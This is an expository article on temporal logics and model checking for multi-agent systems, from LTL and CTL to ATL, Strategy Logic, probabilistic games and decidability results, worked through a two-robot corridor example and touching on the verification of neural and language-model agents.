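# Temporal logic for multi-agent systems, and what is lost when neural agents are simplified for verification

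## Agents, models and temporal logic: the basics

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about how a system changes over time, such as "two robots never collide" or "every request eventually gets an answer." In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) adapted it from philosophers' tense logic to reason about computer programs. He had in mind programs such as operating systems, which run without a planned end and so have no final output by which to define their correctness. Computer scientists have since written model checkers, programs that decide whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a temporal formula.

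Researchers now apply these tools to systems of several agents, some of which run on neural networks. A network is usually too large to include in such a model unchanged, so modelers leave it out, shrink it or approximate it. A proof about the simplified model may then not hold for the real agents. Researchers can use theorems to determine part of what is lost, but they need experiments to determine the rest.

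### Agents, joint actions and transitions

An agent, loosely, is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. No stricter definition is generally accepted. The textbook *Multiagent Systems*, by Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown, gives none and instead describes multiagent systems as systems of several autonomous entities whose information or interests diverge. Robots sharing a warehouse and programs bidding against each other in an auction both fit that description.

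The standard model of such a system is a transition system. It consists of a set of states (snapshots of everything relevant at one moment), one or more initial states, and a rule for which states can follow which. Each state is labelled with the basic facts that are true in it, called atomic propositions. With several agents, the next state depends on what all of them do. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) uses a version in which every agent picks a move at every step, and the combination of moves, called the joint action, determines the next state. A run is an infinite sequence of states that starts in an initial state and follows the rule. If the system stops, the last state repeats forever.

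The running example has two robots, A and B, waiting at opposite ends of a corridor that is wide enough for one. At every step, each robot chooses "go" or "wait". A robot that goes alone reaches the other side in one step. If both go at once, they crash, and a crash is permanent. Once a robot is across, it has left the corridor and its later choices have no effect. The atomic propositions are *a* (A is across), *b* (B is across) and *crash*.

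| State | Labels | Both wait | A goes, B waits | A waits, B goes | Both go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | Start | A-over | B-over | Crash |
| A-over | *a* | A-over | A-over | Done | Done |
| B-over | *b* | B-over | Done | B-over | Done |
| Done | *a*, *b* | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Crash | *crash* | Crash | Crash | Crash | Crash |

The table has 20 entries because there are five states and four joint actions. In general, as *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) notes, the number of entries is the number of states times the number of joint actions, which is the number of actions per agent raised to the power of the number of agents. If ten robots share the corridor and a crash occurs whenever two enter together, there are 1,025 states and 1,024 joint actions, or just over a million entries. With twenty robots, there are about 1.1 trillion.

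The table lists everything that can happen under any choices the robots make. Giving each robot a control rule narrows these possibilities. If A always goes and B goes only once A is across, the only remaining run is Start, A-over, then Done forever.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is about single runs. Its formulas combine atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then") and with temporal operators, of which four do most of the work:

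- **X** (next). X *a*: at the next step, A is across.
- **G** (always). G ¬*crash*: the robots never crash.
- **F** (eventually). F (*a* ∧ *b*): sooner or later, both robots are across.
- **U** (until). ¬*b* U *a*: A gets across at some point, and B is not across at any step before that.

Only the operators X and U are basic. Merz's *Model Checking* defines "until" as follows: φ U ψ holds on a run s₀ s₁ s₂ … if, for some position k ≥ 0, ψ holds on the run from s_k onwards and φ holds on the run from every earlier position. "Eventually φ", written F φ, abbreviates *true* U φ, and "always φ" abbreviates ¬F ¬φ.

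Operators can be nested. For example, G (*request* → F *grant*) means that every request is followed, immediately or later, by a grant. GF *p* means that *p* is true infinitely often, and FG *p* means that *p* stays true from some point on.

A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do. The unrestricted corridor fails all four formulas in the list, because the run in which both robots go at once violates the second and the run in which both wait forever violates the others. The rule that sends A first leaves only one run, which satisfies all four.

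### Computation tree logic

LTL cannot express that something is possible, because an LTL formula has to hold on every run. Computation tree logic (CTL) can, because its formulas describe the tree of futures that branch from a state. CTL puts a path quantifier in front of each temporal operator, either **A** for "on every path from here" or **E** for "on at least one path from here". In *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, Clarke, Emerson and Sistla (1986) describe AF *p* as "*p* is inevitable" and EF *p* as "*p* potentially holds". The following typical formulas are evaluated at Start, with no control rule in force.

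| Formula | In English | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| AG ¬*crash* | On every path, the robots never crash | False: both may go |
| AF (*a* ∧ *b*) | On every path, both robots eventually get across | False: both may wait forever |
| EF (*a* ∧ *b*) | On some path, both robots eventually get across | True |
| EG ¬*crash* | On some path, the robots never crash | True |
| EX *crash* | Some possible next state is a crash | True |
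| AX *a* | In every possible next state, A is across | False |
| E[¬*b* U *a*] | On some path A gets across, and B is not across before that | True |

LTL and CTL can each express properties that the other cannot. The CTL formula AG EF (*a* ∧ *b*) has no LTL equivalent. It means that, whatever has happened so far, both robots can still get across, which is false in the corridor because the system can never leave Crash. CTL cannot express the LTL formula FG *p*. The obvious candidate, AF AG *p*, is not equivalent, as Merz shows with a three-state system. In the first state *p* is true, and the system may stay there or move to a second state, where *p* is false. From the second it must move to a third, where *p* is true forever. Every run satisfies FG *p*, because it either stays in the first state forever or reaches the third. But on the run that stays in the first state, the system could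 move to the second at any step, so AG *p* ("on every path, always *p*") never becomes true, and AF AG *p* is false. CTL\* covers both LTL and CTL by letting path quantifiers and temporal operators combine freely.

EF (*a* ∧ *b*) is true if the two robots can get across by acting together. It does not show whether A could do so if B didn't cooperate. Other operators express what a coalition can guarantee and what an agent knows.

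### Safety and liveness

Most requirements are of two kinds. A safety property means that nothing bad happens, and a liveness property that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can repair the damage. G ¬*crash* is one: once the crash has occurred, the rest of the run is irrelevant. A property is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch has some continuation that satisfies it. F (*a* ∧ *b*) is one, because however long the robots have waited they might still cross. (The definition ranges over all sequences of states, including those that the system itself cannot produce, so the permanence of a crash makes no difference here.)

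Many properties are neither pure safety nor pure liveness properties. The formula ¬*b* U *a* combines a safety property, that B is not across before A, with a liveness property, that A gets across. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

Safety and liveness properties need different proofs. To prove safety, it is enough to find a condition that holds at the start, that every transition preserves, and that rules out the bad event. To prove liveness, we need a quantity that must keep shrinking until the good event occurs. When A goes first and B follows, this quantity can be the number of robots still to cross, which falls from two to one to zero.

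A system can easily satisfy a specification that has only safety properties without doing anything useful. If both robots follow the cautious rule "go only when the other is across", they never crash because neither ever moves. The newsletter Computer Things says more generally that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, which is true for plain prohibitions but not for deadlines. "A is across within five steps" is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, since nothing after the fifth step can undo a violation, and a robot that stands still violates it.

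### What a model checker does

A model checker takes a description of a system, usually one with finitely many states, and one or more temporal formulas. It reports whether the model satisfies each formula. If the model does not, the checker normally returns a counterexample, which is a run that violates the formula. Katoen's *Introduction to Model Checking* lists a third outcome, familiar to practitioners, in which the checker runs out of memory and the user has to make the model smaller and try again.

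For CTL, the procedure of Clarke and colleagues works through the formula from its smallest parts outwards and marks every state in which each part is true. To check EF (*a* ∧ *b*) in the corridor, it first marks Done, the only state where *a* and *b* are both true. It then works backwards and marks every state with a transition into a marked state, first A-over and B-over and then Start. Crash is never marked. Since Start is marked, the formula holds. The running time grows in proportion to the length of the formula multiplied by the size of the model (states plus transitions).

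For LTL, the checker usually searches for a run that violates the formula. It turns the negation of the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the violating runs, then steps the automaton and the model in parallel. If the search finds a path leading into a loop that the automaton accepts, that path and loop are the counterexample. For F (*a* ∧ *b*), the loop is Start repeating forever. For G ¬*crash*, the first step is enough to show a violation. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, but formulas tend to be short, and in practice the size of the model sets the limit. When Merz wrote his tutorial, this kind of search could handle roughly one to ten million reachable states.

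A model checker's result applies to the model and may not hold for the real system. Merz's example is the Needham–Schroeder protocol, in which two parties, Alice and Bob, exchange encrypted random numbers to convince each other of their identities. The protocol had been in print for about 17 years when researchers found a serious flaw in it by model checking. In Merz's reconstruction, the checker SPIN finds the attack in a fraction of a second. Alice opens a session with an intruder, who uses her number to pose as her to Bob, and Bob is convinced that he is talking to Alice. Adding Bob's name to the second message blocks the attack, and SPIN then confirms all the required formulas. But the model allows each honest party only one session and lets the intruder remember only one message. It would miss an attack that needs an honest party to run two sessions at once, and Merz says that the clean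 result does not prove the protocol correct. A quirk of the model can also produce a counterexample that matches no run of the real system.

The corridor model has the same weakness, because its table assumes that a crossing takes exactly one step. If the real robot A needs three seconds to cross and B sets off one second after it, they collide, but the model moves from A-over to Done without a crash. The result also depends on how the model represents time. In the example that Clarke and colleagues use, two processes compete for a shared resource, and each transition is a step by exactly one process. If the corridor were modelled that way, the table would lose its last column. No transition would lead to Crash, and AG ¬*crash* would be true, although the robots would be no safer.

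Engineers use temporal formulas in four ways. In proof, a checker shows that every run of a finished design satisfies the formula. In synthesis, a program derives the design from the formula. Manna and Wolper did this in *Synthesis of Communicating Processes from Temporal Logic Specifications* for the part of a program that coordinates messages. In training, a learning agent receives a reward for runs that satisfy the formula. At run time, a monitor checks each of the agent's actions against the formula and may block one that would violate it.

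### Neural networks and language-model agents

So far each robot has followed a rule short enough to write down. Many real agents instead contain a neural component, which is a function from numbers to numbers whose coefficients, called weights, come from training on data. The usual building block is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant to get a number z, and outputs max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and zero otherwise.

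Suppose that B measures the distance *d*, in metres, between A and the mouth of the corridor, and feeds it to a network with two such units:

f(*d*) = max(0, *d* − 2) − max(0, *d* − 5).

The output is 0 when *d* is below 2 metres, *d* − 2 between 2 and 5 metres, and 3 above 5 metres, so its graph has three straight pieces. Any network built from ReLU units is likewise piecewise linear, in as many dimensions as it has inputs. If B goes whenever f(*d*) exceeds 1, it goes whenever A is more than 3 metres away, which is easy to see from the graph. But a network with *n* units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of units switched on and off, each with its own linear formula, and at a few hundred units there are too many to list.

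The inputs are another obstacle. In the table, all B knew about A was whether *a* was true. The distance *d* can take infinitely many values, and even a greyscale camera image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values, a number with about 24,000 digits. *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, 2023) describes how this complicates model checking. In an ordinary model, the checker looks up whether an atomic proposition is true in a state. When an agent contains a network, the checker may have to compute everything the network could output over an infinite set of inputs. This problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time as networks grow.

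A language-model agent is even harder to put in a table. A language model is a very large neural network that produces text piece by piece, normally by drawing each piece at random from a probability distribution computed from the text so far. It becomes an agent when the software around it, called scaffolding, feeds it observations and carries out the actions it writes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines such agents as systems in which the model selects and sequences tool calls, sub-tasks or robot actions. Temporal formulas about these agents are fairly easy to write. One example from the paper is G (¬*auth* → ¬*access*), which means that the agent never reads data while unauthenticated.

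The difficulty is in the states. According to Dantas and colleagues, a state of such an agent would have to record the progress of the task, the agent's memory and the history of its tool calls, much of which is free text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different texts of 1,000 pieces, and any of them might change what the agent does next. If two language models steered the corridor robots and exchanged messages to settle which goes first, every message would be part of the state. The same state could also lead to "go" one time and "wait" the next, because the model draws its words at random.

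Existing tools work around this in one of two ways. Some build their states from recorded traces of the agent's behaviour. Others fix a small set of states in advance and replace the model with a component that may return any of several listed answers. Even so, Dantas and colleagues judge that current verifiers can handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions in a bounded setting such as a household, but not the plans of 50 to 500 or more actions common in software engineering and web navigation.

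## Logics for what agents can achieve, know and make likely

LTL and CTL don't represent whose choices lead to which run. When two robots, A and B, are controlled separately, we also want to know what A can achieve whatever B does.

Alur and colleagues illustrate the gap with processors that share a memory. No processor *p* should be locked out forever, and engineers had specified this in CTL as AG (EF *read* ∧ EF *write*), where *read* and *write* mean that *p* gets access. The formula is true even if *p* gets access only when all the other processors help, so it can be true even when one faulty or hostile processor could block *p* forever.

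### Alternating-time temporal logic

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) replaces CTL's path quantifiers with an operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ for each set of agents C, called a coalition. Its models are concurrent game structures, which are transition systems with joint actions. The corridor table is an example.

A strategy tells an agent which move to make after each finite history of states. Once the members of C have fixed their strategies, the other agents' choices determine which run occurs. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ is true in a state if the members of C have strategies, one each, such that every run that can still occur from there satisfies ψ. ATL formulas follow this grammar, with F defined from U as before:

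φ ::= *p* | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ X φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ G φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ (φ U φ)

The lockout requirement becomes ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ G (⟨⟨*p*⟩⟩ F *read* ∧ ⟨⟨*p*⟩⟩ F *write*), where ∅ is the empty coalition. It means that at every point of every run, *p* can eventually get read access and can eventually get write access, whatever the others do.

| Formula | In English | At Start |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ¬*crash* | A alone can prevent a crash | True: A waits forever |
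| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F *a* | A alone can make sure that it crosses | False: B may go at the same step |
| ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ G ¬*a* | B alone can keep A from crossing | False: A may go when B waits, or after B has crossed |
| ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ F (*a* ∧ *b*) | Together they can get both across | True: A goes first, then B |

The second and third rows show that neither robot controls whether A crosses, because they move simultaneously. Alur and colleagues point out that this cannot happen in a turn-based model, where only one agent has a choice in each state. If we simplified the corridor so that the robots took turns, the order of moves would determine which robot had control. If B saw A's move before choosing its own, B could keep A out by going exactly when A goes. If A saw B's move first, A could guarantee its own crossing.

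A model checker for ATL marks states much as one for CTL does, but its backward step marks every state where C has moves that lead into a marked state whatever the others do, rather than every state with a transition into a marked state. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F *a*, it first marks A-over and Done. It then adds B-over, where A only has to choose "go". It doesn't add Start, because "go" may lead to Crash from there and "wait" may lead back to Start.

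CTL is the part of ATL that uses only two coalitions, the empty one and the one containing all agents. The empty coalition controls nothing, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ means "on every path". The coalition of all agents expresses "on some path", because together they can steer the system along any path.

ATL requires a coalition operator directly in front of each temporal operator, while ATL\* allows any LTL formula after ⟨⟨C⟩⟩. For example, "A and B together can avoid a crash and get both across" is ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ (G ¬*crash* ∧ F (*a* ∧ *b*)), which puts two temporal conditions on the same run. *Comparing variants of strategic ability* (Bulling and Jamroga, 2013) uses a spaceship that must never crash and must eventually land to show that such formulas lie outside plain ATL. In the corridor, the formula in the fourth row of the table has the same effect, because no run passes through Crash on its way to Done. *Cooperative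 Concurrent Games* notes that ATL\* also contains LTL, as the formulas that put "on every path" in front of an LTL formula.

Security often depends on who is in the coalition. Bulling, Goranko and Jamroga (2015), in *Logics for Reasoning About Strategic Abilities in Multi-player Games*, model a prison with two exits, each with a guard who expects a different password. Frank, a prisoner, has learned both passwords. Charlie, an internal guard whom Frank has bribed, can keep quiet or alert the others. The formula ⟨⟨Frank⟩⟩ F *escaped* is false, because Charlie may raise the alarm, but ⟨⟨Frank, Charlie⟩⟩ F *escaped* is true, so the prison is secure against Frank only if Charlie doesn't help him. The CTL formula EF *escaped* is true and does not distinguish the two cases.

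Coalition operators can also be nested. In a railway example, Alur and colleagues require that a gate controller can keep out any train that has no permission to enter:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ G ((*out* ∧ ¬*grant*) → ⟨⟨*controller*⟩⟩ G *out*)

The train cannot guarantee that it will ever enter, because the controller may deny every request. Under the fairness assumption that a controller receiving infinitely many requests must grant infinitely many of them, the train can guarantee entry by continuing to request it. A weaker assumption, that the controller must eventually grant a request that stays pending, is not enough, because the controller can deny each request immediately so that none stays pending.

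An inner operator lets agents choose new strategies, which can be misleading. In the corridor, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ F (*a* ∧ *b*) is true because A can ensure that it always remains possible for both to cross. A can do this by waiting forever, but then A never crosses. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ means that C has a strategy that guarantees ψ. If the members of C run trained neural networks, their strategies are already fixed, and the formula may be true even if the networks don't follow a strategy that guarantees ψ.

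### Strategy Logic and equilibria

In ATL\* strategies have no names, so a formula cannot refer to the same strategy twice or compare one strategy with another. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, extended an earlier logic for two players who take turns into a general Strategy Logic. It adds three constructions to LTL. In the notation used here, ∃*x* means "there is a strategy *x*", ∀*x* means "for every strategy *x*", and (A, *x*) means "A follows *x*". With three agents, the ATL\* formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G ¬*fail* becomes

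∃*x* ∃*y* ∀*z* (1, *x*) (2, *y*) (3, *z*) G ¬*fail*.

The order of the quantifiers can change whether a formula is true. In the corridor, ∃*x* ∀*y* (A, *x*) (B, *y*) F *a* is equivalent to the ATL formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F *a*, which is false. With the order reversed, ∀*y* ∃*x* (A, *x*) (B, *y*) F *a* is true, because if A knows B's whole plan in advance, A can go at a step when B waits, or let B cross first.

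Two agents can also share one strategy. The formula ∃*x* (A, *x*) (B, *x*) F (*a* ∧ *b*) means that both robots can get across while running the same program. It is false because both see the same history, so they always choose the same action at Start and either wait forever or crash. The formula with separate strategies for A and B is true. Randomizing could let the robots choose different actions, at some risk of a crash.

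The best-known property that needs named strategies is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Suppose that each agent *i* has a goal given by an LTL formula ψᵢ. Mogavero and colleagues express the existence of an equilibrium as

∃*x*₁ … ∃*x*ₙ (1, *x*₁) … (*n*, *x*ₙ) ⋀ᵢ ((∃*y* (*i*, *y*) ψᵢ) → ψᵢ).

For every agent *i*, the part after ⋀ᵢ requires that if any strategy *y* would achieve *i*'s goal while the other agents keep their strategies, then *i*'s present strategy achieves it too. ATL\* cannot express this, and the extra expressive power of full Strategy Logic means that checking it takes far more computation.

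Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues argue in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) that when agents pursue goals, checking that a property holds on all runs is the wrong test if some of those runs involve irrational behaviour. In rational verification, the user instead supplies the agents' goals and asks whether an LTL formula holds on some, or on every, run that a Nash equilibrium can produce.

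In the corridor, let A's goal be F *a* and B's goal be F *b*. AG ¬*crash* is false, as before, but G ¬*crash* holds in every equilibrium. If both robots were about to go at the same step, A could do better by waiting one step and then crossing. Waiting forever isn't an equilibrium either, because either robot could reach its goal by going. Every equilibrium therefore gets both robots across.

Now suppose that each robot wants to be first, so that A's goal is ¬*b* U *a* and B's is ¬*a* U *b*. "Both go at once" becomes an equilibrium. A fails to reach its goal, but it would also fail if it waited, because B would cross first. The same is true of B. In other equilibria, one robot goes and the other gives way, so G ¬*crash* holds in some equilibria and not in others. The result of rational verification therefore depends on whether the model has the right goals, and on the notion of rationality.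 Gutierrez and colleagues treat Nash equilibrium as a starting point and mention stricter alternatives, such as strong Nash equilibrium, which also requires that no group of agents can all do better by changing their strategies together.

### Probabilities and rewards

Under the second set of goals, a crash is no worse than coming second for a robot that wants to be first, because an LTL goal is either achieved or not. Probabilistic versions of ATL allow finer distinctions. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes one whose models are concurrent stochastic games. In these games, a joint action leads to a probability distribution over next states, which can represent noisy sensors or unreliable hardware, and agents may choose their moves at random.

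The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≥q [ψ] means that C can make the probability of ψ at least *q* whatever the others do. To measure quantities such as time or energy, the modeller attaches numbers called rewards to states and actions. ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ R≤x [F φ] then means that C can keep the expected total reward until φ becomes true at or below *x*. If each step in the corridor has a reward of 1, ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ R≤2 [F (*a* ∧ *b*)] is true, because A and B can both be across after two steps.

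Thresholds change what A can guarantee on its own. We saw that ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F *a* is false, since B might go whenever A does. But B must choose without seeing A's choice, so A can be unpredictable. Let *v*ₖ be the highest probability with which A can guarantee that it crosses within *k* steps.

- With one step, *v*₁ = 0. B may go.
- With two steps, A should toss a fair coin. If B waits, A succeeds by going, and if B goes, A succeeds by waiting and crossing afterwards. Either way A has an even chance, so *v*₂ = 1/2.
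- With *k* steps, A should go with probability 1/*k* at the first step, and if both robots are still waiting, with probability 1/(*k* − 1) at the next, and so on. This gives *v*ₖ = 1 − 1/*k*.

With 100 steps available, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ P≥0.99 [F *a*] is true. Without a time limit, A can meet any threshold below 1, but not 1, because to cross while B waits, A must at some step go with positive probability, and B may go at the same step. "A can get across" is therefore true if the specification requires a probability of 99 per cent, but false if it requires certainty.

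Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe model checking that works backwards in the same way and solves a one-step game in each state. In one example, several users share a communication channel, and two messages sent at the same time are likely to fail. One user wants to send a message before a deadline while the others try to prevent it. The user's best strategy is again to pick the sending time at random at first, then to send without delay once the others have finished or the deadline is close.

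The same logic covers equilibria with graded outcomes. In another example, three cars meet at an intersection, and the second car's path crosses those of the other two. A car that gets through safely scores 5 and a car that yields scores −5, except that all score −10 if all three yield. In a collision, the car with right of way scores −100 and the one that should have yielded scores −1,000. In the equilibrium with the highest total score, the second car yields and the other two proceed. To model a reckless second driver, Kwiatkowska and colleagues change only that driver's score for the case where all three cars proceed, setting it to −4.5. This driver now scores higher by colliding with the other two than by yielding to them, which scores −5. In the equilibrium that now has the highest total score, the reckless driver proceeds and the other two yield.

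### Teams whose size can change

All the formulas so far name their agents, which is awkward when agents can join or leave the system. De Masellis and Goranko (2019), in *Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems*, replace the names with counts of agents. Their agents are interchangeable, so the next state depends only on how many agents choose each action. With ten agents and two actions, each state has 11 cases instead of 1,024 joint actions. A formula can express that *n* controllable agents can ensure a property against at most *m* uncontrollable ones. Both *n* and *m* can be fixed numbers or variables quantified by "for all" or "there is".

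Their security example is a fortress with three entrances. Each entrance needs a certain number of defenders to hold it against any number of attackers, and with fewer it may fall. In the formal model, the fortress is captured only if all three entrances fail at once. So if that number is ten for some entrance, the formula "ten defenders can hold the fortress forever against any number of invaders" is true, because all ten can stand there. Because the formulas count agents, they can no longer single one out, so they cannot express "Robot A gets across."

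### Knowledge

The logics described so far do not specify what each agent can observe, but interpreted systems do. *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (Jha, Belardinelli and Toni, 2019) defines them with a private local state for each agent and an environment state that agents may observe. Together, these states form the global state. Each agent's protocol lists the actions available to it, based only on its own local state and the environment's state.

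The formula K*ᵢ* φ, read as "agent *i* knows φ", is true in a global state if φ is true in every reachable global state that agent *i* cannot tell apart from it. Suppose that each robot in the corridor can sense only whether it has crossed. In A-over, *a* is true but K_B *a* is false, because B cannot tell A-over apart from Start, where *a* is false. Secrecy, a typical security property, can be written as G ¬K*ᵢ* *key*, which means that intruder *i* never learns that the key has a certain value.

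Van der Hoek and Wooldridge's *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time* combines knowledge with ATL's coalition operators in a logic called ATEL. In ATEL, ¬⟨⟨*i*⟩⟩ F K*ᵢ* *key* means that the intruder has no strategy that guarantees it will eventually know the key. The combination exposes a problem with standard ATL, where a strategy may depend on the full global state. A formula about what an agent can achieve may therefore be true only because of a strategy that relies on facts the agent cannot observe.

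### Information, memory and uniformity

To rule out such plans, we can require strategies to be uniform, meaning that an agent takes the same action in any two situations it cannot tell apart. We can also choose whether agents have perfect recall, and can base their actions on everything they have observed so far, or are memoryless, and can use only the current observation. These two choices give four readings of every coalition formula.

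The fourth row of the ATL table, ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ F (*a* ∧ *b*), shows the difference. Each robot again senses only whether it has crossed.

| | Memoryless | Perfect recall |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot sees the full state | True: B goes once A is across | True: the same plan works |
| Each robot sees only whether it has crossed | False | True: A goes at step 1, B at step 2 |

In the false case, each robot's observation stays the same until it crosses, so its action does too. If both robots' actions are "go", the robots crash. If one robot's action is "wait", that robot waits forever. With recall, B can count steps and doesn't need to see A.

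The usual checking method, which works backwards, also gives the wrong answer in the false case. B can get across from A-over by going, so the formula is true there. The robots can reach A-over from Start in one step if A goes and B waits, so the method marks the formula as true at Start too. But B cannot tell Start from A-over, so it cannot follow a strategy of waiting in one and going in the other. Bulling and Jamroga show that the equivalences that justify this step-by-step method can fail under imperfect information. They also show that most of the standard readings of ATL differ in which formulas are true in every model, and in this sense are different logics.

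When agents have full information, giving them memory does not change which plain ATL formulas are true, but it can change which ATL\* formulas are true. For example, a guard at a junction can walk to the left or the right gate and back. The formula ⟨⟨*guard*⟩⟩ (F *left* ∧ F *right*) is true if the guard remembers which gate came last, but false if the guard has no memory and so turns the same way every time. When agents have memory but imperfect information, no algorithm can check ATL in general.

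Requiring strategies to be uniform still leaves open which states they must succeed from. Goranko (2024) distinguishes objective ability, where a strategy must succeed from the actual state, from subjective ability, where it must succeed from every state the agent considers possible. Suppose Frank, with Charlie on his side, stands at one exit of the prison and cannot tell which guard he is facing. If it is Alex, the strategy "give Alex's password" succeeds, so Frank and Charlie are objectively able to bring about the escape. But as far as Frank knows, the guard could be Bob, in which case the same strategy would get him caught. If subjective ability depends on what Frank knows, he lacks it. Moving to the other exit doesn't help, because he doesn't know where he started.

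Whether runs must end can also matter. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) defines ATL\* both for infinite runs and for finite runs that stop in a final state. If we make Done and Crash the final states of the corridor, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F *a* becomes vacuously true. When A waits forever, no run reaches a final state, so there is no finished run in which A has failed to cross.

Which assumptions about information and memory are safe depends on the claim. A proof that a defender can keep a system secure may not hold for a real defender with a partial view if the proof assumes full information. A proof that an intruder with full information and perfect memory cannot break in also holds for an intruder with less of either. Limiting what a coalition's opponents can see does not change whether ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ is true, because the formula already has to hold against every sequence of moves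 they could make. For neural agents, the network's design partly determines which assumptions apply. A network that computes each action from the current camera image alone is a memoryless uniform strategy, whatever the rest of the model assumes about information and memory.

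## Theorems on which properties can be checked

A verification problem is decidable if a single algorithm, given any model and any formula of the right kind, always stops with the correct answer. For decidable problems, complexity theory measures how fast the required time and memory grow with the size of the input. PTIME contains the problems solvable in polynomial time, which means time bounded by a fixed power of the input size. A problem is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and in coNP if it can check a proposed counterexample that fast. NEXPTIME and coNEXPTIME are the exponential-time counterparts of NP and coNP. PSPACE allows polynomial memory and any amount of time, and EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. EXPTIME allows exponential time, and 2EXPTIME allows doubly exponential time, such as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for an input of size n. A problem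 is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

### Finite models

The costs in this table refer to an explicit model, one that lists every state and transition as the corridor table does.

| Logic | Model and formula both grow | Formula fixed, model grows |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | PTIME-complete | Linear time |
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | Linear time |
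| ATL, full information | PTIME-complete | Linear time |
| ATL\*, full information | 2EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial time |
| Strategy Logic, full information | Decidable, but no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time | Polynomial time |
| ATL, imperfect information, no memory | Δ₂P-complete | NP-hard |
| ATL, imperfect information, perfect recall | Undecidable | Undecidable |

When agents have full information, the formula accounts for most of the computation. An LTL checker's automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. For ATL\*, the checker has to solve a game in which a strategy's choices can depend only on events so far. This requires a deterministic automaton, whose next state is fixed by its current state and the latest event, and making the automaton deterministic can add a second exponential increase in size. In Strategy Logic, each switch between "there is a strategy"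 and "for every strategy" can add another exponential increase.

Most formulas are short, but the bounds in the right-hand column can still be large because explicit models of many agents are enormous, as the table for twenty corridor robots showed. An algorithm that runs in time linear in the size of such a table takes time exponential in the number of robots. If the input is instead a short program for each agent, CTL model checking becomes PSPACE-complete and ATL model checking EXPTIME-complete.

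### Imperfect information and memory

The last two rows of the table differ only in what agents remember. These rows matter in practice because full information is often an unrealistic assumption for distributed systems, as Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone (2022) point out in *An Abstraction-refinement Framework for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems*.

The undecidability proof uses Turing machines, which are mathematical models of a computer with a finite control unit and a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it halts. If we can translate every machine into a model and a formula whose truth would show whether the machine halts, then no algorithm can decide the truth of all such formulas either.

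Alur and colleagues announced that model checking ATL is undecidable under imperfect information and perfect recall, based on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) gave the first formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. They translate each Turing machine into a finite model with three agents, in which the formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G *ok* is true exactly if the machine never halts.

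A finite model cannot hold an infinite tape, so the construction encodes the tape across many runs. Agent 3's choices early in a run determine whether that run represents the first cell, the separator after it, the second cell, and so on. Each run records what is in its own cell and whether the head is there.

When the head moves right, the information has to pass from one run to another. Uniform strategies make this possible because they require an agent to act the same way in runs it can't tell apart. Before a run branches off to its cell or separator, agents 1 and 2 receive signals in turn, and each sees only its own. Agent 1 has seen two signals in both the run for cell 2 and the run for the separator after it, so it can't tell these runs apart. Agent 2 has seen two signals in both the run for that separator and the run for cell 3, so it can't tell those apart either.

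Suppose the head is at cell 2 and moves right. In the run for cell 2, agent 1 can keep *ok* true only by choosing an action that names the move. It must then choose the same action in the separator's run, where the state now records the move. Agent 2 must name the move at the next step of the separator's run, so it also names it in the run for cell 3, which puts the head in that cell. Two steps of the model simulate one step of the machine. If the machine halts, agents 1 and 2 eventually cannot keep *ok* true.

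The construction needs agents that can count any number of signals, because the tape is infinite. An agent without memory has only finitely many uniform strategies, so a checker can try them all. For example, a corridor robot that senses only whether it has crossed has two possible observations. With two actions to choose from, it has four strategies, so the checker has 16 pairs of strategies to try for two robots.

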